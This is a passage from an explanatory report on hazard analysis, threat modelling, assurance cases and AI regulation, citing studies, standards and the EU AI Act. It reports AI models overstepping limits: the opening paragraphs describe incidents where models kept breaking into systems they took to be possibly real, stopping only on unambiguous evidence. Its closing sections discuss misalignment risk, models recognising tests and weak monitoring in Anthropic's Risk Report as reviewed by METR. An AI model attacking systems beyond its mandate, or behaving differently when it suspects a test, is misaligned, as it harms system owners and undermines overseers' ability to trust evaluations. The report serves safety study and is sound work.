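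The first explanation of an incident may be wrong. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In September, it withdrew that account after rerunning the models from points in the transcripts with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped on its own in the original incident but usually kept attacking in the reruns. Closing the connection would have prevented the break-ins without correcting either model, so Anthropic added pre-release tests for this behaviour.

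The first search was also incomplete. It covered about 141,000 test runs but missed the earliest incident, from January, which came to light in August while staff were collecting transcripts for an outside investigator. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It had begun looking only because of OpenAI's disclosure, which is a good argument for checking one's own assumptions after another company has an incident.

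Near misses, in which a product enters a hazardous state but nobody is hurt, can provide the same information with less harm. In the earlier example, the delivery robot was in a hazardous state on one trip in 1,000 and hit somebody on one in 50,000. A company that makes 5,000 trips a week would expect about five hazardous trips every week but only one collision every ten weeks. If a new model doubled both rates, the company would expect about 40 hazardous trips in four weeks instead of 20, which is hard to overlook. Expected collisions in that time would rise from 0.4 to 0.8, which the company would probably not notice.

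A robot that fails to detect a pedestrian leaves no record of the miss. The company could look for misses by running a slower, more accurate model over the stored video each night, or by counting the times a remote operator had to stop a robot that was not braking. The slower model will overlook some of the same people if it was trained on the same images, so the company should also have staff watch a random sample of the video.

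## Evidence on whether the methods work and who uses them

Keeping an assumption register, redoing parts of an analysis after each change and studying near misses take time that a team could spend on its product. Whether this is worthwhile depends on whether teams can use the methods in practice, whether the methods find problems that other approaches miss, and whether finding those problems reduces harm. Each question needs separate evidence, because a company can fill in an FMEA table and learn nothing from it, or find a new hazard and never fix it.

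### Who uses the methods

Outside regulated industries, few machine-learning teams seem to do formal hazard analysis. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022) reports interviews with four people from industry, three consultants and a university teacher. Only one of the eight described a formal process that the company tracked, and even that company had trouble keeping up with changes to its products. The teacher covered fault trees in class but saw no sign that students used them later. The researchers had approached 37 people, and two of those who agreed asked to see the questions first to get approval. People willing to discuss hazards probably think about them more than most, so formal analysis may be even rarer than it was among these eight.

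For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues, who later developed PHASE, interviewed 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. The interviewees usually began by brainstorming informally about possible harms and looking at what others had written about similar products. Four of the companies had formal ethics reviews. The researchers then introduced FMEA and STPA, spending about 15 minutes on each. The interviewees liked the structure of both methods, though STPA was less familiar. These were only first impressions, since none of the interviewees had a background in safety engineering and 15 minutes is too short to learn how much work a real analysis takes.

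Both sets of interviews took place before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and practice may have changed since. But in 2025 Hong and colleagues wrote that practitioners seldom try to anticipate hazards in this way. Published research is mostly about physical machines. Of the 31 papers in the survey by Qi and colleagues, 27 applied STPA to vehicles, aircraft, ships, robots or similar equipment.

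Threat modelling is more common, at least in software generally. In *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* (2025), 17 of 26 interviewees agreed that it is widely used and eight disagreed. Teams often did it informally, and only five interviewees, from regulated fields such as cars and medicine, mentioned formal methods based on a model of the system. In a survey for *State of Threat Modeling 2024-2025*, a report from the community group Threat Modeling Connect, 88 percent of respondents said their company used STRIDE, according to the Shostack + Friends Blog. People who answer a survey about threat modelling probably do it already, so this figure shows that STRIDE is popular among them, but not how many companies do threat modelling. Grofsky (2025) cites another survey, in which only 10 percent of IT leaders were confident that their threat modelling covered most of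 their applications.

The evidence is thinner for machine learning. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners, but they used "threat model" in the researchers' sense, a set of assumptions about one attacker, and did not measure how many teams analyse their whole system for threats. They asked who could reach the respondents' training data, models and predictions. All six kinds of attack they considered, including poisoning and evasion, were relevant in practice, but outsiders often had less access than academic papers assume. For instance, they could change a smaller share of the training data or send fewer queries. Respondents' knowledge of AI security made no difference to how exposed their systems were, perhaps because business needs decide who gets access.

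*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites two older studies that suggest many practitioners are poorly prepared for threats to machine-learning systems. In interviews at 28 organisations, Kumar and colleagues found that most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure these systems. Boenisch and colleagues found low awareness of security and privacy threats among 72 participants, who prioritised making their products work.

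### What stops teams

Time is the most obvious obstacle. Martelaro and colleagues interviewed one person who complained that as soon as you finish reviewing the work, you have to start again. Another interviewee had tried to introduce a new hazard analysis method at a company, which appreciated the thinking it encouraged but could not fit the method into the schedule.

Expertise is also scarce. According to Hong and colleagues, hazard analysis often falls to software developers or model builders who know little about safety engineering. Teams also sometimes exclude people who could help. One team left its designer out of discussions about hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title".

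Incentives may be harder to change. Interviewees in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* said that companies reward research teams for papers and product teams for launches, and a risk review can delay both. The people who find a risk may have no authority to fix it. Some organisations also avoid looking for hazards because a written record could make them culpable later. One company instead paid employees a bonus if a failure they had predicted in writing happened. This encourages people to report hazards, but an employee whose warning led the company to prevent the failure would presumably get nothing.

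Many teams also focus on the model instead of the product. Small companies may employ only data scientists, who often consider the hazards of each model without asking how it fits into the rest of the system. A research scientist at a larger company said it was very difficult to get people to write down a model of the entire system. This is a serious obstacle because STPA and threat modelling both depend on a diagram of the whole system.

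Some interviewees said they would try STPA only if they saw concrete evidence that it works, but such evidence is hard to collect until more teams try it.

### What the methods find

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), 21 engineering and computing students looked for software safety requirements in three systems: a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warning system. They worked in three groups of seven, and each group used a different method on each system, after two hours of training in that method. The table shows averages over the three systems.

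| Method | Share of all the requirements reported | Share of the types of requirement covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA took about 23 percent longer than FMEA but produced about 36 percent more requirements, so it produced more per minute. The students found all three methods about equally easy to use and understand.

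The three figures in the first column add up to 100 percent. If the researchers had counted a requirement only once when several groups found it, the overlap would have pushed the sum above 100. It is hard to believe that three groups studying the same train door had no requirements in common, so the researchers probably counted duplicates separately. If so, the column shows only how much each group wrote. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also don't describe any check of whether the requirements were correct or important. The second column is more informative because repeating an idea in different words does not increase its figures. However, the experiment produced only nine group reports, all by people with little experience. Fault trees were also at a disadvantage because they are meant to explain one known failure, not to produce a long list.

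Abdulkhaleq and Wagner mention an earlier study that compared STPA with the aviation industry's standard process on an aircraft's wheel brakes. STPA identified hazards that the standard process had missed, especially ones involving software and people. Leveson, who invented STPA, was one of the researchers, so an independent replication would be more convincing.

In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried three threat modelling methods on a small company's product. The product uses language models to read customers' emails and write market reports. They compared the results with an earlier edition of OWASP's top ten risks for language models, nine of which applied to the product. A method based on STRIDE found threats in three of the nine categories, and ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI found threats in four. All three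 methods missed supply chain risks, excessive agency and misinformation, among others. The STRIDE-based method also missed prompt injection, although the product reads emails from outside the company.

A team could have covered all nine categories by reading OWASP's list, probably in an afternoon. Unlike the list, the three methods also identified which parts of the product were exposed. Seven of the company's developers read a report on the results and rated ThreatFinderAI highest, perhaps because it was the only method with supporting software. One said the team would not have noticed on its own that data could leak through cloud services. This is modest evidence that a small team can learn something new from a method, though none of the seven had applied the methods themselves.

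An older study by Scandariato and colleagues, which Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite, found that STRIDE was relatively time-consuming and that analysts using it tended to overlook threats. Neither the students' experiment nor the trial at the small company included a group that only brainstormed, so they can't show whether a formal method is better than what the 30 interviewees were already doing.

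### Whether two teams agree

If two teams analyse the same product and their lists have little in common, each has probably missed a lot. A formula that biologists use to estimate animal populations makes this more precise. If the first team finds *n*₁ hazards, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* are on both lists, the total number is roughly

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

Suppose one team finds 40 hazards in the train door, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all the hazards, there are 60 in total. Together the teams have listed 50, so about ten remain. If only five were on both lists, the estimate would be 240, and the teams would have found 65 of them. This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Both teams will find the obvious hazards, so the true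 total is likely to be higher than the estimate.

The students' experiment cannot provide such an estimate because only one group used each method on each system. The drone wargame gives a rough indication, since both sides used versions of STPA-Sec and the defenders still missed more than half of the attacks.

In a more direct test from chemical engineering, seven teams in the European Union's ASSURANCE project, which reported in 2002, analysed the risks of the same ammonia store. They mostly agreed on how severe the possible accidents were, but their estimates of how often these would happen differed widely. This is another reason to sort findings by severity before likelihood. Teams might agree less about a machine-learning product, because engineers have much more experience with ammonia than with the side effects of an email assistant.

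### Analyses written by language models

Language models could reduce the time and expertise these methods require. Judging them requires knowing how many of their findings are correct and how many real hazards they miss. The studies below mostly address the first question, since nobody has a complete list of a product's real hazards to compare with.

In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's wheel-braking system and asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Reviewers familiar with STPA judged 39 of the control actions (78 percent) correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five incorrect. They accepted 49 of the 50 loss scenarios (98 percent).

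The second figure is too high. The input included hazards from the STPA handbook's examples of other systems, such as a satellite and a nuclear power plant, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about these hazards. In one, a communication error keeps a satellite from collecting scientific data. The reviewers marked all 22 as correct and useful, even though the researchers had defined a scenario as incorrect if it did not concern the system. If none of the 22 belongs in an analysis of aircraft brakes, the acceptance rate falls to 54 percent. Two earlier studies found that about half or less of such output was correct.

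When the researchers asked GPT-4o to check pairs of hazards and losses, it also identified a connection missing from one of the handbook's examples. The example lists the hazard that someone who is not a patient is exposed to radiation, but does not connect it with the loss "physical injury to a patient or nonpatient".

Grofsky built AegisShield, a tool that uses a language model to generate threats with STRIDE and match them to techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. The evaluation compared more than 8,000 generated threats with 243 that experts had written for 15 case studies. The generated threats were easier to read than the experts' and similar in meaning, and the tool matched 85.4 percent of them to an ATT&CK technique. None of these measures tests whether a threat applies to the system being analysed. For example, "An attacker steals an administrator's password" would do well on all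 three even if the product had no administrator accounts.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, point out that a tool for hazard analysis can itself be hazardous, for example by citing a safety standard that does not exist or sending out a report that still contains errors. They applied STPA to such tools and derived 21 principles for the content of an analysis and eight for the software around the model, such as logging every request. Their own tool emails a report or saves it as a PDF only if the report passes automatic checks or an engineer writes down a reason for overriding them.

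They then had the tool analyse its own design. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, it produced text that matched 18 of the 21 principles and all eight of the others. With two weaker models it matched 12 and three. The scoring was fairly generous because a program searched the text for certain word patterns, so a passing mention could count. An apparent jump to full marks in an earlier experiment disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with the models' randomness turned off. Their test of the tool's behaviour is more persuasive. Adding the 21 principles to the model's instructions raised the average safety score by 79 percent on 20 adversarial test cases that they had not used to write the principles. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference.

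A long list of findings is hard to review well even when most of them are correct. Tetteh and colleagues' tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, depending on the model and the system. At five minutes each, 183 take more than 15 hours to review. If 22 percent are wrong or useless, as with GPT-4o's control actions, the reviewer has to find about 40 bad entries in a list that otherwise looks sensible. Reviewers who have just approved 50 good entries may stop reading closely, which may have happened with the accepted satellite scenarios. A team can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by planting ten wrong entries in the list. If the reviewers catch only six, they are probably also missing about 40 percent of the model's own mistakes.

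A team that starts with a model's long, well-organised list may also trust it too much and not look for hazards it omits. Writing its own list first and then using the model's to find gaps would be safer. A second model is a weaker check than a second team, because models trained on much the same text will tend to overlook the same hazards. Comparing two lists is also difficult. An early version of Tetteh and colleagues' tool reported total disagreement between two models that had only given the same controllers different names.

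### Whether the methods reduce harm

None of these studies followed a product into use to see whether the analysis led to fewer injuries, leaks or unfair decisions. The Google pilot study of STPA comes closer because it connected defects with actual incidents, but judging in hindsight that an analysis would have prevented an incident is easier than using the analysis to prevent one. The SecMLOps experiment showed that certain defences worked, but not that the team needed a threat model to choose them.

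People who recommend hazard analysis therefore often point to aviation. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* states that safety engineering has significantly reduced accidents in fields such as aerospace and medical devices, but gives no figures. The low fatality risk of commercial jets shows that a complicated and dangerous technology can become very safe in an industry that routinely analyses hazards. The industry's example also suggests that such analysis is compatible with commercial success.

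But aviation's record cannot show how much of the improvement came from hazard analysis, because over the same decades airlines also got more reliable engines, better weather forecasts, flight simulators, and independent accident investigations. Regulators require hazard analysis, so there is no comparable group of airliners built without it, and its widespread use doesn't prove that engineers find it helpful. Martelaro and colleagues cite Rae and colleagues, who question the usefulness of some methods because little is known about how professionals use them.

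A completed analysis can also be wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An automatic flight-control function contributed to both crashes. Boeing had assessed the function's hazards, but had assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly if it activated by mistake. In both accidents, the crew faced several alarms at once and lost control of the aircraft.

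How far aviation's experience applies to machine learning is uncertain. Airliner designs change slowly and crashes are obvious, whereas a company may retrain a model every month, and someone unfairly refused a loan may never learn that the decision was unfair. Hazard analysis also does not address some objections. For example, it might make software that guesses people's gender slightly safer, but it would not satisfy people who think nobody should automate that judgement.

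A direct test would be difficult because accidents are rare. Suppose a company runs two fleets of delivery robots, one designed with hazard analysis and one without. Collisions happen on one trip in 100,000 in the fleet designed with hazard analysis and one in 50,000 in the other. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the company would need about 2.5 million trips per fleet, enough to expect about 25 collisions in the first and 50 in the second. If each fleet made 5,000 trips a week, the experiment would last almost ten years, and the company could not change either fleet's model in that time.

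Counting hazardous states would be much faster. If robots in the second fleet go too fast while failing to recognise a pedestrian on one trip in 1,000, the same calculation requires 50,000 trips per fleet, or ten weeks. The result would be indirect, since it assumes that collisions fall in proportion to hazardous trips. With only one team per fleet, the better robots might simply have had better engineers, so the experiment would need several teams using each approach.

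## Assurance cases, standards and law

An assurance case presents evidence as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. A railway, for example, can't run two fleets of trains for ten years to learn which door design injures fewer people, so it has to use evidence it can collect beforehand to decide whether a new door is safe enough.

The writer of an assurance case splits one broad claim into subclaims until each is small enough to support with evidence. *Safety* lists several kinds of evidence: test results, formal proofs, expert opinion, safeguards in the design, and records showing that the team followed a sound process. The writer also argues that the subclaims are together enough to support the main claim, and states the assumptions under which all of this holds.

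### A case for the train door

This invented case covers one hazard, the door closing on a passenger. As before, the rates apply to occasions when someone is in the doorway as the door is about to close.

```
CLAIM: The door traps at most 2 passengers in a million.
ARGUMENT: A passenger is trapped only if the model and the sensor
both miss them, or if an operator wrongly overrides both.
├─ Subclaim 1: The model misses at most 1 passenger in 1,000.
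│  Evidence: no misses in 3,000 independent test pictures
├─ Subclaim 2: When the model misses someone, the sensor also
│  fails at most 1 time in 1,000.             <-- WEAKEST LINK
│  Evidence: the sensor reopened the door after all 40 known misses
└─ Subclaim 3: A wrong override happens at most 1 time in a million.
   Evidence: none on 3 million such occasions on older trains
ASSUMPTIONS: Passengers and lighting resemble those in the tests.
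The new trains have the same override controls as the old ones.
```

The arithmetic is correct, since 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 + 1/1,000,000 is 2 in a million. But at 95 percent confidence, 40 successes out of 40 are compatible with a sensor that fails in 7 percent of the cases the model misses. The evidence therefore supports a claim no stronger than a risk of about 73 in a million. The evidence is weaker still if the company found the 40 misses in the sensor's own log, because a passenger whom the sensor also missed would not appear there. The company could get better evidence by switching the model off on a parked train and testing the sensor on 3,000 difficult cases, such as children's fingers and coat belts.

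*Safety* gives three questions for evaluating a case: whether the evidence for each of the lowest claims is strong enough, whether the subclaims are enough to support the claim above them, and whether any subclaim is missing. In this example, a subclaim is missing if the controller ignores both the model and the sensor after three failed attempts to close. A reviewer who checked only the evidence for the three subclaims would not notice this.

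### Confirmation bias and its remedies

People who write an assurance case are trying to show that a system is safe, so they tend to look for evidence that it is. *Safety* warns that evaluators can share this bias and accept the evidence they receive without asking which hazards the case omits. A tidy diagram may then create more confidence than the evidence justifies.

A Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. Those involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

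The usual remedy is to have somebody argue the opposite. Nancy Leveson has recommended that engineers try to show that a system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis. Some safety engineers also record "defeaters", which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, and keep each one in the case until someone answers it. For the door, one defeater would be "frost may disable the camera and the sensor together." Independent evidence also helps, and the National Academies committee recommends that a separate team collect its own data for verifying a learned model. These measures help little if the reviewers report to the manager who has promised a launch date.

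Publishing an assurance case lets more people look for gaps. Aurora, a developer of self-driving vehicles, has published the claims and subclaims of its case without the evidence, so outsiders can judge whether a claim is missing but not whether the claims are true.

### What the main standards require

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics in road vehicles. Developers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often the vehicle is in the relevant situation, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. A table then shows whether ordinary quality management is enough or the event needs an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, which determines how rigorous the development must be. A life-threatening event in an everyday driving situation gets level D if fewer than 90 percent of drivers could control it, and level C if slightly more could. The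 level can therefore depend on an assumption about how people will react, like the one Boeing made about pilots.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the intended function is inadequate or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. The team looks for triggering conditions, such as low sun that blinds a camera. It must reduce the known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

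ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI in road vehicles. It requires the team to derive safety requirements for the AI component from those of the vehicle, to manage data sets through their own life cycle, and to support its conclusions with an assurance argument. It also covers monitoring after release. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, which ISO can publish sooner than a full standard.

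UL 4600 requires a safety case for autonomous products, including driverless vehicles. It contains long lists of topics that the case must address and requires independent assessment, but it doesn't prescribe a design or a maximum accident rate. The company must also define indicators that show whether the claims in its case still hold once the product is in use.

The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US standards agency NIST in 2023, applies to any AI system. It has four functions: govern (assign responsibility and set policies), map (establish the purpose, context and people affected), measure (assess the risks) and manage (prioritise and treat them). It is the least specific of the five documents and does not prescribe a method of hazard analysis, so two companies could both follow it and do very different amounts of work.

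### Where the standards fit learned models badly

For software at level D, ISO 26262 strongly recommends that testers show that each condition in the code can by itself change the outcome of a decision. This is a good way to find untested branches in a speed controller. A neural network, however, performs nearly the same calculations on every picture, so testers can exercise almost all of its code with a handful of pictures and still learn little about whether it finds pedestrians.

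The National Academies committee traces many such problems to the missing specification. Because the training examples cannot include every possible input, engineers have to assume that the model will respond sensibly to inputs between them. The committee therefore recommends specifying the data, including how much the team needs and how the data must vary. For the train door, the requirement might be "2,000 pictures of children, in at least five kinds of light, with and without pushchairs." An auditor can check whether the pictures meet this requirement, but a model trained on them may still miss a child.

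Safety standards also rely on operating limits. A company might approve a driving system only for motorways in daylight and good weather. But the car may need a learned model to recognise fog, and that model makes mistakes too. So does a novelty detector, a component that raises an alarm when an input is unlike anything in the training data. Testing one requires examples of novel inputs, which the committee describes as a paradox, because a team that has collected such examples will usually want to train on them, and then they are no longer novel. The test results hold only if future novelties resemble those known today, which nobody can check before deployment.

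Ordinary training also minimises the average error, so it may trade accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. The committee proposes a catalogue of operating scenarios, each with its own accuracy target, so that a good result on empty motorways cannot make up for a bad one at pedestrian crossings. This is practical where engineers can list the scenarios, as in a warehouse, but harder on a city street.

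The committee concludes that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards and calls for a new engineering discipline that combines machine learning with systems engineering. Meanwhile, a company can meet every process requirement and still have little evidence about the model itself.

### Binding duties under the EU AI Act

Standards are generally voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act legally requires every high-risk AI system to have a risk management system (Article 9) and appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).

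Under Article 9, as published in 2024, the provider (usually the developer) must work through these steps repeatedly during the system's whole life:

- identify and analyse known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended
- estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse
- evaluate further risks that monitoring reveals after release
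- adopt measures against the risks, so that what remains is acceptable

The provider must also test the system before release against metrics and thresholds it has set in advance. The Act does not require FMEA, STPA or any other particular method.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to fool the model, and attacks on confidentiality. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must also address feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A provider would find it hard to choose suitable measures without something like threat modelling, though the article does not mention it.

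"High-risk" is a legal category, and many hazardous products fall outside it. Annex III of the Act lists models that decide who is creditworthy, but probably doesn't cover a photo filter or an assistant that sends email. Cars, trains and aircraft have their own safety laws, so Articles 9 and 15 do not apply directly to the driverless train's door, even though it could kill someone. EU lawmakers must, however, take such requirements into account when they revise those laws.

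Neither article binds providers yet. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives two dates:

| Systems | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

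One reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Authorities presume that a provider following these standards has met the corresponding legal requirements (a "presumption of conformity"). The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and according to the European Parliament, they had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment made mostly cosmetic changes and only gave Brussels more time. A provider could use that time to carry out its first analysis, since it will need one whatever the standards contain.

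### Codes that call for threat modelling

The British government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, from January 2025, explicitly calls for threat modelling. It uses "shall" for what a company must do to claim that it follows the code. Developers and operators "shall" analyse the threats to their AI system, including poisoning and attempts to find out what was in the training data. They must repeat the analysis when they add or change a setting. If developers cannot resolve a risk, they must tell the system's operators, who can then include it in their own threat models.

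The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice applies to developers of models such as GPT and Gemini. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to society, and following the code is one way to show compliance. The code asks developers to model how a risk could develop into harm, set acceptance thresholds with a safety margin and, under certain conditions, use independent assessors. Unlike a harmonised standard, it does not give a presumption of conformity.

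*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) sometimes use "threat modelling" to mean studying the threats that an AI system poses to society, not attacks on the system. A company can therefore truthfully say that it does threat modelling if it has studied how criminals could use its model to write malware, even if it has never asked who could poison the model's training data.

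### Open problems for frontier developers

The Oxford-led paper by Ziosi and colleagues compares frontier developers' practices with established risk management. In US civil aviation, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must not happen more than once in a billion flight hours. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. For example, a company may adopt stricter safeguards once a model can give substantial help with making a biological weapon. Such a threshold is easier to test than a probability of harm, but it leaves out other factors that affect the risk, such as how many people would try to make a weapon and what else they would need.

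Some companies compare a new model's risk with that of their previous model or a competitor's. Small increases in risk can then add up unnoticed, which Ziosi and colleagues call a "boiling frog" dynamic. The FDA advises comparing each new version of a device with the original as well as with the previous version, which would make the total increase visible.

They also question whether safety cases suit frontier AI at all. Engineers developed safety cases for mature technology, and a case is less useful when the risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. It cannot rule out a risk that nobody has thought of. These are good reasons not to treat a case as proof. But a developer will have some reason for releasing its model whether or not it writes a case, and outsiders can criticise that reasoning more easily if it is written down.

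### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains such an argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. It supported this conclusion with eight numbered claims, some with subclaims, and listed limitations.

Claim 3 is that severe, undetected misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Its four subclaims each describe such misalignment only as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support the stronger claim if they are reasonably separate pieces of evidence. But models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, a listed limitation that could weaken several subclaims at once. Claim 7, that the threat modelling is sufficient, is even harder to support, because no method can guarantee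 a complete list of hazards.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

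The reviewers accepted the main claim but doubted much of the support for it. This matters for the next model because an argument based on limited capabilities weakens as models improve, whereas one based on good safeguards might still hold.

METR's review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not examine the company's systems. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions. METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's feedback. Ziosi and colleagues identify such veto rights as a common weakness of assessments that companies describe as external.

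METR had much more access for a later assessment of a different risk, that AI could dangerously speed up AI research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.
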